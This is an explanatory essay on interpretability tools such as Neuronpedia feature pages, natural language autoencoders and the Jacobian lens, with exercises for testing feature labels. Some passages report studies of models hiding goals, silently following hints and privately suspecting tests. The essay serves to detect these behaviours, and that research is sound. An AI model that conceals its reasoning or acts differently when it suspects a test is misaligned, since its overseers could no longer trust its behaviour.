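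Such a comparison would do much to settle the question. Researchers would choose 100 prompts at random, not just promising ones. For each prompt, one group would study the graph and write down which features to suppress and what the model would then say. Another group, or a language model, would make the same kind of prediction from the prompt alone. As a control, researchers would also suppress random active features of similar strength. Prompts for which the graph suggested nothing would count as failures. With 100 prompts, a success rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

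The joint review suggests a complementary test, in which researchers train secret knowledge or hidden goals into a model and see whether others can find them. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can check explanations against it rather than judge how good they sound. The reviewers also want to measure how long people take to reach a correct hypothesis with different tools, including trying out prompts.

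If people with graphs predicted the model's behaviour much better than people without them, the defenders would be right that graphs reveal things that guessing doesn't. If both groups did equally well, graphs might still help a teacher illustrate what they already know about a model, but students should not treat a graph as a discovery.

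## Displays that put activations into words

Feature pages and attribution graphs require work from visitors, such as reading examples, questioning labels and deciding what a box stands for. Two displays that Neuronpedia added in 2026 require much less. The natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists words for it. Neuronpedia says the autoencoder translates activations "into plain English" and the lens shows concepts that a model "holds in mind". Whether those descriptions are fair depends on what each method measures.

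### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the first method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text instead of a list of feature activations. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five snippets about it, up to about 500 tokens in all. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and produces an activation.

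Training makes the rebuilding error small:

loss = average of ‖h − h′‖²

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the rebuilt one. The verbalizer writes several passages for the same activation, and training favours the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest. The researchers report the result as a share of the variation in the activations:

score = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The average activation, h̄, is the best guess without any knowledge of the text, and always guessing it scores 0. If activations typically lie a squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the rebuilt activations have a squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

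A fresh copy of a model writes nonsense when an activation takes the place of a word, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor both need a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5, which never sees an activation, reads snippets of text and lists what a hypothetical language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer practises producing these lists from activations, and the reconstructor practises producing activations from the lists. Opus is instructed to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", which is partly why an explanation can read like commentary on a mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that the style of the lists survived later training, and they accept that the warm-up introduces unknown biases.

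### What close rebuilding guarantees

The reconstructor receives only the text, so a score of 0.7 means that the text carries a lot of information about the activation, not that 70% of its sentences are true. The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became garbled while the score went up, presumably because the verbalizer's garbled text worked as a code for the reconstructor.

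To test the finished autoencoders for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the words' ordinary meaning.

Text can also score well by describing what the model has just read. The warm-up alone, in which the text is a kind of summary, scores 0.3 to 0.4, and finished explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. So a visitor who reads that an activation concerns Korean history may learn only what the prompt already showed.

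The verbalizer is a language model, so its description can include inferences that the original model has not made. Suppose an activation represents "Dallas" and a request for a capital, but the model has not yet inferred "Texas". The verbalizer could supply the missing step and write "Austin". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of inference the most worrying problem with the method. An SAE feature is only a weighted sum with a threshold, so it can add much less.

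### Invented details

The researchers warn that explanations contain plainly false claims about the input. They call the rate "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat throughout training. For one input about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the input didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text in this way.

Such errors could survive because training does little to correct a wrong name if the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation from the names of two kings of one dynasty. The researchers' deletion experiment fits this account. Deleting a false but related claim from an explanation made the reconstruction worse than deleting an unrelated one, and deleting a true claim made it worse still. These differences hold on average but are too noisy to test a single sentence.

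They advise trusting themes over details and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. But they could check only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, and a claim such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked that way.

Researchers found an indirect way to check the explanations for one kind of hidden state, the model's suspicion that a conversation is a test. They counted the conversations in which the explanations mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of real tests the share was above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own replies never mentioned a test. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged. Mentions of tests in the explanations therefore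 seem to rise and fall with the model's suspicion, although a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model sees a 20% chance that it is being tested.

These results come from Claude Opus 4.6. Visitors to Neuronpedia use autoencoders for open models, which may invent more or less.

The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house" instead.

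That is good evidence that the rabbit was in the model's plan. But the same explanation mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and somebody asking for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. The experiment doesn't support those parts, and a reader who learns that the explanation passed a causal test could easily believe all of it.

### How the Jacobian lens gets its words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July. The lens estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if an activation changed slightly. It calculates this directly, without a second model to write a description.

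The software takes the derivative of the last layer's activation vector with respect to the vector at an earlier layer. Both vectors are lists of numbers, so the result is a table, called a Jacobian matrix, that records how much each number at the end changes when each number at the earlier layer changes a little. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand passages:

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t)

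The average covers every token t and every token t′ at or after it. It keeps general tendencies and cancels effects that depend on one context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening a direction changes the score of "spider" by +0.6, +0.3 and +0.3 in three passages, and the score of "Tuesday" by +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The averages are 0.4 for "spider" and 0 for "Tuesday".

To read a new activation h, the software calculates

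scores = softmax( W_U × norm(J h) )

J turns h into an estimate of its effect at the last layer, "norm" rescales the result, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order, and the display shows the highest-ranked tokens. The list of promoted tokens on a feature page comes from nearly the same calculation, but without J.

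The formula produces a ranking for any activation, even when the ranking means nothing to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues found the lists noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers the lists instead predict the next token. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express.

### Tests of the listed words

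On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, picking the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

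The swap of "France" for "China" that made the model answer "yuan" was part of a harder test, in which one swap had to change the answers to several questions. Across 16 types of question, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

These successes could mean only that the lens finds one of many directions with the same effect. The researchers therefore built directions for concepts without the lens, from the model's average activations. They split each direction into the part that a handful of lens directions could reproduce, which they call the J-space part, and the remainder.

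| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item in the top five answers | Question with a middle step: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately built direction | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the directions for the naming task, and usually 10–15% in those for the questions, yet it had most of the effect on what the model reported or worked out. This is the best evidence that the listed words are concepts available to the model.

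*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside interpretability researcher, considers a simpler explanation of the Claude experiments. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might reach "Paris" without a middle step, by combining a general direction for Frenchness with one for capitals. Exchanging "France" would then work for the same reason as exchanging "Paris", and at the same depth. In Claude, exchanging the middle concept took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer, which the reviewer accepted as evidence against the simpler explanation. But on some prompts the reviewer tried with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two exchanges worked about equally well. Visitors to Neuronpedia look at open models like this one, so they should be slower to assume a middle step than the Claude results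 suggest.

Two other experiments show that a list can include a word that isn't affecting the model's output and omit information that is. In one, Claude read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lists at similar rates whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the question was about the language, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In the other, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lists.

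### The October revision

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced an improved version called the J++ lens. The original weights every position in the thousand passages equally, though some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists.

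The new lens also borrows a change from *R-Lens*, which tried to make the early layers clearer by altering how derivatives pass back through the model. A filter then removes spurious words from the list. Ayonrinde and Lindsey write that the new lens brings out the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either older version. They ask readers to treat the update like a few minutes of talk at a lab meeting. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B.

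Filtering odd words out of the list is clearly an improvement for researchers. But newcomers lose a warning, because odd words are a sign that the method is unreliable at that point. The filtered list may be cleaner but no more informative.

The evidence on other models is mixed. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the original lens did worse than the version without J at every layer tested. It used 30 passages, later 150, on a small model from 2019. The small amount of text is probably not the cause, since the reviewer reports that lenses made from ten passages are almost as good as the full version. A small model may do less of the multi-step reasoning that the lens picks up.

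### "Holds in mind" and "plain English"

Neuronpedia's phrase "holds in mind" has some basis in an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting and found "orange" at the top of the lens's list. The phrase describes that experiment well but fits an ordinary list less well, because the lens measures what an activation tends to make the model say, averaged over many contexts. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in an activation, and most of what a model computes lies outside it. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) more carefully describes what a lens produces as "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant output".

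A list of 25 words may represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space* reports a comment by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene that the roughly 25 active concepts overlap so much that perhaps six are distinct.

Popular accounts describe the findings in stronger terms than the paper does. Gurnee and colleagues report that a model "struggles" with complex internal reasoning when they suppress the J-space, whereas Anthropic's summary for general readers says the model loses "its higher-order cognitive functions". The Decoder's title, *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, goes further. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, observes that many people on both sides of the debate took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. The paper takes no position on subjective experience, and Hugging Face's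 explainer, *J-Space*, concludes that the result doesn't settle the question.

"Translating" is the more misleading of Neuronpedia's two descriptions. A translator starts from a text with a meaning, and a second translator can check the result. With the autoencoder, the only check during training is whether another copy of the model can rebuild the numbers. A clumsy but accurate description would be "a guess, in English, from which a second model can roughly rebuild the activation". In its announcement, titled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", Anthropic writes that earlier tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

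### A first look with the lens

The reviewer's early work shows a large gap between noticing a word and understanding it. With two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, the reviewer built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short passages. They used it to examine the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the lists shortly before "song" and "poem".

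The team then looked for the same tokens elsewhere and found them common in crossword clues, tweets and wordplay, fairly frequent in ordinary chat, and rare in Wikipedia articles. When the team added text that made the genre clear, the tokens mostly disappeared. Suppressing them made the model worse at working out what an ambiguous sentence was. The reviewer's best guess is that the tokens mark a real process for resolving ambiguity, but the results are preliminary in the reviewer's view because it is hard to rule out that the suppression just damaged the model.

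A newcomer seeing the same screen might conclude in a few seconds that the model was asking itself what the line meant. The reviewer made a similar guess, but the newcomer would have skipped the work that supports it. A newcomer who can't read Chinese would more likely dismiss the tokens as noise, which is the right response to many lists in the early layers. The finding also depended on Qwen's vocabulary, in which a whole Chinese phrase can be one token. The reviewer suspects that English models have the same concept, but the lens would have no single token for it.

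One commenter on Hugging Face used Neuronpedia's lens to debug a prompt with a lot of mathematics in it, hoping the lists could show "exactly why an agent is failing". The reviewer concluded that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and that users should expect false positives.

A commenter on the review tested this with Neuronpedia's lens for another Qwen model, which researchers had set up so that it sometimes followed a hint without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting those cases, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control texts with nothing to find, the lens stayed at what the commenter counts as chance, so the expected false positives didn't appear. This was one test of one behaviour, but tests like it could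 show whether people learn more from the lists than from the transcript.

### Readable answers and hidden doubt

Visitors need no training to read an explanation written as a sentence, whereas a page of top examples takes patience and some knowledge of what the examples leave out. Free text can also express ideas that no single feature covers. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the autoencoder's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated foreign replies. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask if they had used a method that requires one.

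Supporters can add that the words can be tested, as the spider and rabbit experiments show. Such tests don't need a large laboratory. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, used Neuronpedia's published lens on a laptop to build steering directions for a small Qwen model from a few words. This worked well for simple behaviours such as answering in capitals, but badly for behaviours that a few words can't describe. But Makwana wrote code to do it, and a failed test is hard to interpret. The rabbit edit failed about half the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested several possible reasons unrelated to whether the explanation was right.

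One objection to these displays is that fluent text hides uncertainty better than a messy list does. A short label on a feature appears beside the passages that might contradict it, but in an explanation of Korean records, the correct theme and an invented chronicle appear in the same confident prose. A reader can catch that error by checking the input, but can't check a sentence about the model's suspicions or plans that way. Nobody has compared how much people trust the two kinds of display, and the studies of chatbot dashboards don't answer that question.

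This objection applies less to the lens than to the autoencoder, because a jumble of unrelated words looks like a failure. Making the autoencoder's text more readable might also make it less informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing deteriorated during training even as the explanations became more informative. When they had a model rewrite the explanations to be coherent, which included removing contradictory claims, the rebuilding score dropped substantially. The contradictions contained some of the information about the activation, so tidying the text for beginners would remove that information.

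## Lessons and page designs that test a label

What newcomers learn from a feature page depends a good deal on their task. They can read the top examples and agree with the label in seconds, but this teaches them little. Looking for text on which the label fails takes longer. Some published lessons include this exercise, while others end once the learner has seen a pattern.

### What courses ask learners to do

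A graduate course at Northeastern University in Boston sets one of the more demanding tasks. PhD students from fields outside computer science work in teams with computer scientists to study how language models encode concepts from those fields (Northeastern University, 2026). They need to know linear algebra, deep learning and Python before they start.

Northeastern University's *Week 2* sets out an hour of class work on humour. Students search Neuronpedia for features about jokes and puns, then read the top examples and look at what doesn't activate each feature to decide whether it is "clean" or also responds to other concepts. Each student then picks one feature and checks whether it fires at the punchline or earlier, what else activates it, and how similar features behave in other layers. For the last 25 minutes, they use the feature to steer the model's responses to prompts such as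 "What's a banana?", at several strengths and once in reverse.

Learners do look for counterexamples in this lesson, but they aren't told how many to try or what would count as a failure. They also start by searching for humour, and Neuronpedia's usual search relies on the labels, so it mostly returns features that a language model has already labelled as humorous. A class could avoid this by pasting a joke into the site's other search, which runs the text through the model being studied and returns the features that respond most.

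For homework, students build a steering direction from 10 to 20 pairs of prompts and compare it with three to five SAE features. This comparison makes it harder to be impressed by a feature just because it does something. The handout also suggests that students whose first concept doesn't steer well should try another. That is sensible advice for a semester's project, but a class that hears only about the concepts that worked will overestimate how often steering succeeds. The course does return to the problem. Northeastern University's *Week 0* lists validation among the methods for weeks 2 to 8 and scepticism among the topics for weeks 9 to 11.

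ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, has learners build feature pages themselves. Callum McDougall, who wrote the free program behind Neuronpedia's early displays, describes the exercises in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab*, which he updated in October 2024. Learners load SAEs, reproduce the parts of a feature page one at a time, and then practise finding features in a circuit that researchers already understand. Writing the code that selects the strongest passages teaches them that it discards the others.

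ARENA learners can also start with a toy model whose five features they know in advance, and train an SAE that recovers all five. This shows them what success looks like when the features are known. It could also make SAEs seem more reliable than they are, since nobody has a full list of GPT-2's features. McDougall's overview lists finding and interpreting features among the tasks, but not searching for text that contradicts an interpretation.

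An unofficial study guide to the same material, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, is better on this point. Before the session, learners open Neuronpedia and look for one feature that seems to concern meaning, one that seems to concern grammar and one they can't explain. The last task is simple and effective because learners have to look for an uninterpretable feature instead of skipping past it. The guide also warns that a feature can look meaningful because someone cherry-picked its examples, and tells learners to test the explanation with prompts of their own. But it describes the best outcome as finding a feature that "looks far more human-readable than you expected". Finding one that is much less readable than its label suggests would teach at least as much.

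Shorter lessons tend to leave out testing the label. The lesson by Hussein and colleagues shows how a label emerges from examples but doesn't ask the reader to look for counterexamples. llm-workshop-2025's *An ongoing approach to interpret LLMs* (2025) allows five minutes for a demonstration of Neuronpedia and ten for practice. Its printed activity links to an attribution graph for the opposite of "small" and asks for the two most likely outputs and their probabilities, which students can find without looking at any features. The prompt misspells "opposite", and comparing its graph with one for the correct spelling would have given students a reason to look at the features.

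In *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a pair of YouTube videos, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire explain in more depth what the graphs are and how to generate and analyse them. When Lin announced the videos in August 2025, he also introduced the steering controls he had tried on the Dallas graph. These controls let users test a path, but only one they already have in mind. A sceptical learner would also suppress a group that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. In the same release, Neuronpedia added graphs for another model, Qwen3 4B, but without steering, so at first users could not test the paths they drew for that model.

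Some people learn by building an explorer. In *Making an LLM interpretability playground*, a self-taught learner recalls reading Anthropic's work for months with no practical experience and many gaps in understanding. The learner trained SAEs on an educational selection of web pages, and steering with the features then produced formal, textbook-like answers even when a feature's title didn't suggest that style. The learner called the choice of text a mistake. Browsing a finished site can't easily teach how the training text affects the features, because visitors don't see the features that other text would have produced.

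### An exercise for one reader

A self-taught reader can already run a fairer test on Neuronpedia without writing code, using the top examples, the live test box and the button that opens a random feature.

1. Choose a small model such as GPT-2 Small and open a random feature. Keep it even if it looks dull. If it has no known activations, write that down and open another.
2. Cover the label and the list of promoted tokens. A sheet of paper over part of the screen will do.
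3. Read the top examples and write a guess in the form of a rule that somebody else could apply to a new sentence.
4. Write ten sentences that fit the rule and ten near misses, which resemble the first ten but break the rule in one respect. In at least two of the fitting sentences, avoid the word that appears most often in the examples.
5. Decide what counts as firing. The simplest choice is any activation above zero on an ordinary word.
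6. Test all twenty sentences, record the results, and only then uncover the label.

Writing every sentence before testing any of them is important because early results make it tempting to adjust the later ones. The rule should also be as exact as possible. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, who built a site for studying individual weights in a small OpenAI model, aim for a rule that a computer could apply, such as a text-matching pattern or a short program that predicts when a weight matters (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

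Suppose, as an invented example, that the top examples are all about late trains and flights, and the reader guesses "fires when transport is late". The results are:

| Sentences | Tested | Fired |
|---|---|---|
| Late transport, using "delay" or "delayed" | 8 | 8 |
| Late transport, in other words ("the coach came an hour behind schedule") | 2 | 0 |
| Near misses using "delayed" (a book, a reply, a tablet) | 3 | 3 |
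| Other near misses ("the train left on time") | 7 | 0 |

The feature fired on 8 of the first 10 sentences and 3 of the second 10. Treated as a detector of late transport, it scores:

precision = 8 / (8 + 3) = 8/11 ≈ 73%

recall = 8/10 = 80%

Precision and recall swap when researchers grade the label instead of the feature, as in EleutherAI's "stop" example, so the label's precision would be 80% and its recall 73%.

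The pattern of mistakes is more useful than the two scores, which are good enough that a reader might keep the guess. All 11 sentences that activated the feature contain a form of "delay", and none of the other nine does, so the feature probably responds to the word and not the situation. But this new rule comes from the same twenty sentences, so its perfect score on them proves little. The reader should write another twenty to test it, including near misses such as "postponed" and "relay", and report the failed first guess along with the second.

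The 73% precision also depends on which near misses the reader chose. If the second ten sentences had been about gardening, the feature would probably not have fired on any of them, and precision would have been 100%. In ordinary text, precision could be far lower. Suppose 100,000 sentences include 100 about late transport and 1,000 near misses. At the same rates, the feature would fire on 80 of the late-transport sentences and 300 of the near misses, so only 21% of those firings would fit the guess.

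Ten sentences are also very few. If they were a random sample, a score of 8 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 95%. The exercise is much better at showing that a rule is wrong than at showing that one is right.

If the revealed label matches the reader's original guess, the match is weak evidence for either. If they differ, the reader can write sentences for which the two predict different results. A label of "travel disruption", for example, predicts that the feature fires on "the strike closed the station", while a guess of "delay" predicts that it doesn't. The reader can then suppress the feature on a sentence where it fired to test how it affects the model's output.

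Some features won't fit any rule the reader tries, and "unexplained" is then the right answer to record. Repeating the exercise on ten random features and counting the unexplained ones gives a rough idea of how often that SAE's features make sense, which a link to one good feature can't.

### Asking for a guess before showing the label

A page could build in the exercise's main precaution by hiding the label until the visitor has typed a guess. The best-known evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with an AI system's help. Some had to decide before they saw the system's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than displays that gave a recommendation with an explanation.

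People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an explorer that hid its labels might teach more but get worse reviews. This is another reason not to judge a display by how much visitors like it. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

The effect has not been tested in explorers. People know something about food when they judge a meal recommendation, but beginners have less knowledge to guide their guesses about a feature, and those who guess badly may simply switch to the label. Asking visitors for test sentences as well as a guess might prevent this, because they would then have results to compare with the label.

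### Changes to the page

Explorers already have most of the other safeguards somewhere, but rarely together on one page:

| Change | Where visitors can find it |
|---|---|
| Weaker examples beside the top ones | Apollo Research's and Stanford NLP's displays |
| Label scores in view | EleutherAI's small dashboard; some Neuronpedia labels |
| Several competing labels | Some Neuronpedia features |
| What the SAE missed | Error nodes in attribution graphs |
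| A matched feature from a model with random weights | No known example |

Weaker examples are probably the most useful addition, and a larger sample can't replace them. Neuronpedia's page for one feature in Gemma 3 27B draws on 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, compared with 3.1 million for the GPT-2 cat feature. Longer passages show more context, but searching more text makes the top passages more extreme.

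The site for individual weights is better arranged. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch a weight off, measure how much the model's predictions change across many passages, and show examples from different bands of effect size. A feature page could similarly show examples from different bands of activation strength, along with a few passages on which the feature does not activate. In 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* called the test box "a weak form of red teaming", meaning a deliberate search for failures, and suggested that a model such as GPT-4 might help users write test sentences. This would save researchers time, but in a class it would do the part of the work from which students learn most.

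Showing several labels for a feature helps only if visitors use the differences between them. Neuronpedia gives three for a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B: "events or exhibitions showcasing collections of artwork or photography", "displays or exhibitions", and "exhibition display". A sentence about a tractor show fits the second label but not the first, and a sentence about a cracked laptop display would test whether the feature just responds to the word "display". A page could print a sentence like these under the labels, with a button to test it.

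Where a page reports scores, it should also prompt visitors to test the label. The Gemma 3 27B feature has the label "want you to act" and the notice "No Scores". The sample consists of chatbot conversations, so the label probably echoes "I want you to act as", a common opening for role-play requests. A visitor who typed "the doctor wants you to act quickly" would learn more from the result than from a score out of 100.

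Showing what the SAE missed is harder. Neuronpedia keeps SAE evaluations on a separate page, which a visitor to a single feature has little reason to open. A figure for the displayed passage, such as "the SAE rebuilt 80% of this activation", would be more relevant, though it would need a note that the missing 20% could contain anything.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added attribution graphs for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that include attention, using a method from the OpenMOSS research group. According to Lin and colleagues, triangles mark the attention features, and a panel lists the pairs of features that led one token to draw on another. The ordinary graph of the "Aunt Sally" sentence lacks this information. With it, learners can ask why information moved as well as where it went, at least on that model.

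Neuronpedia simplified the sample code on its pages for OpenAI's small Python model because the model had never seen many of the words in ordinary comments and strings, and the raw examples were uninterpretable. The same pages show each neuron's strongest negative activations beside its strongest positive ones, with a separate label for each, so learners can see that a neuron responding to "for" at one end and "sorted" at the other doesn't have a single job. Simplifying the text is a fair choice for this model, but one raw example next to it would show learners what was removed.

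Maps of features need similar care. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues warn that reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate similar features and push unrelated ones together. Visitors to their tool start from a concept, and a network diagram beside the map links features that are close in the original space. But the tool finds features by comparing the concept with the features' labels. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News, and the researchers acknowledge that the results depend heavily on label quality.

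Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) directs people who are new to interpretability to an older demonstration with easier material. A beginner who follows a shared link straight to a feature won't see that advice unless the feature page includes it.

The most unusual change, and probably the most instructive, would be to show a feature of a trained model beside a matching feature of the same model before training, when its weights were random. Both pages would have the label "the word 'file'" and convincing examples. Matching each of Neuronpedia's millions of features would take a lot of computation, and many would have no close match, but a lesson needs only a few pairs. Melissa Wessel's free comparison tool already shows two Neuronpedia features in one window, so the missing part is an SAE trained on a random model and uploaded to the site.
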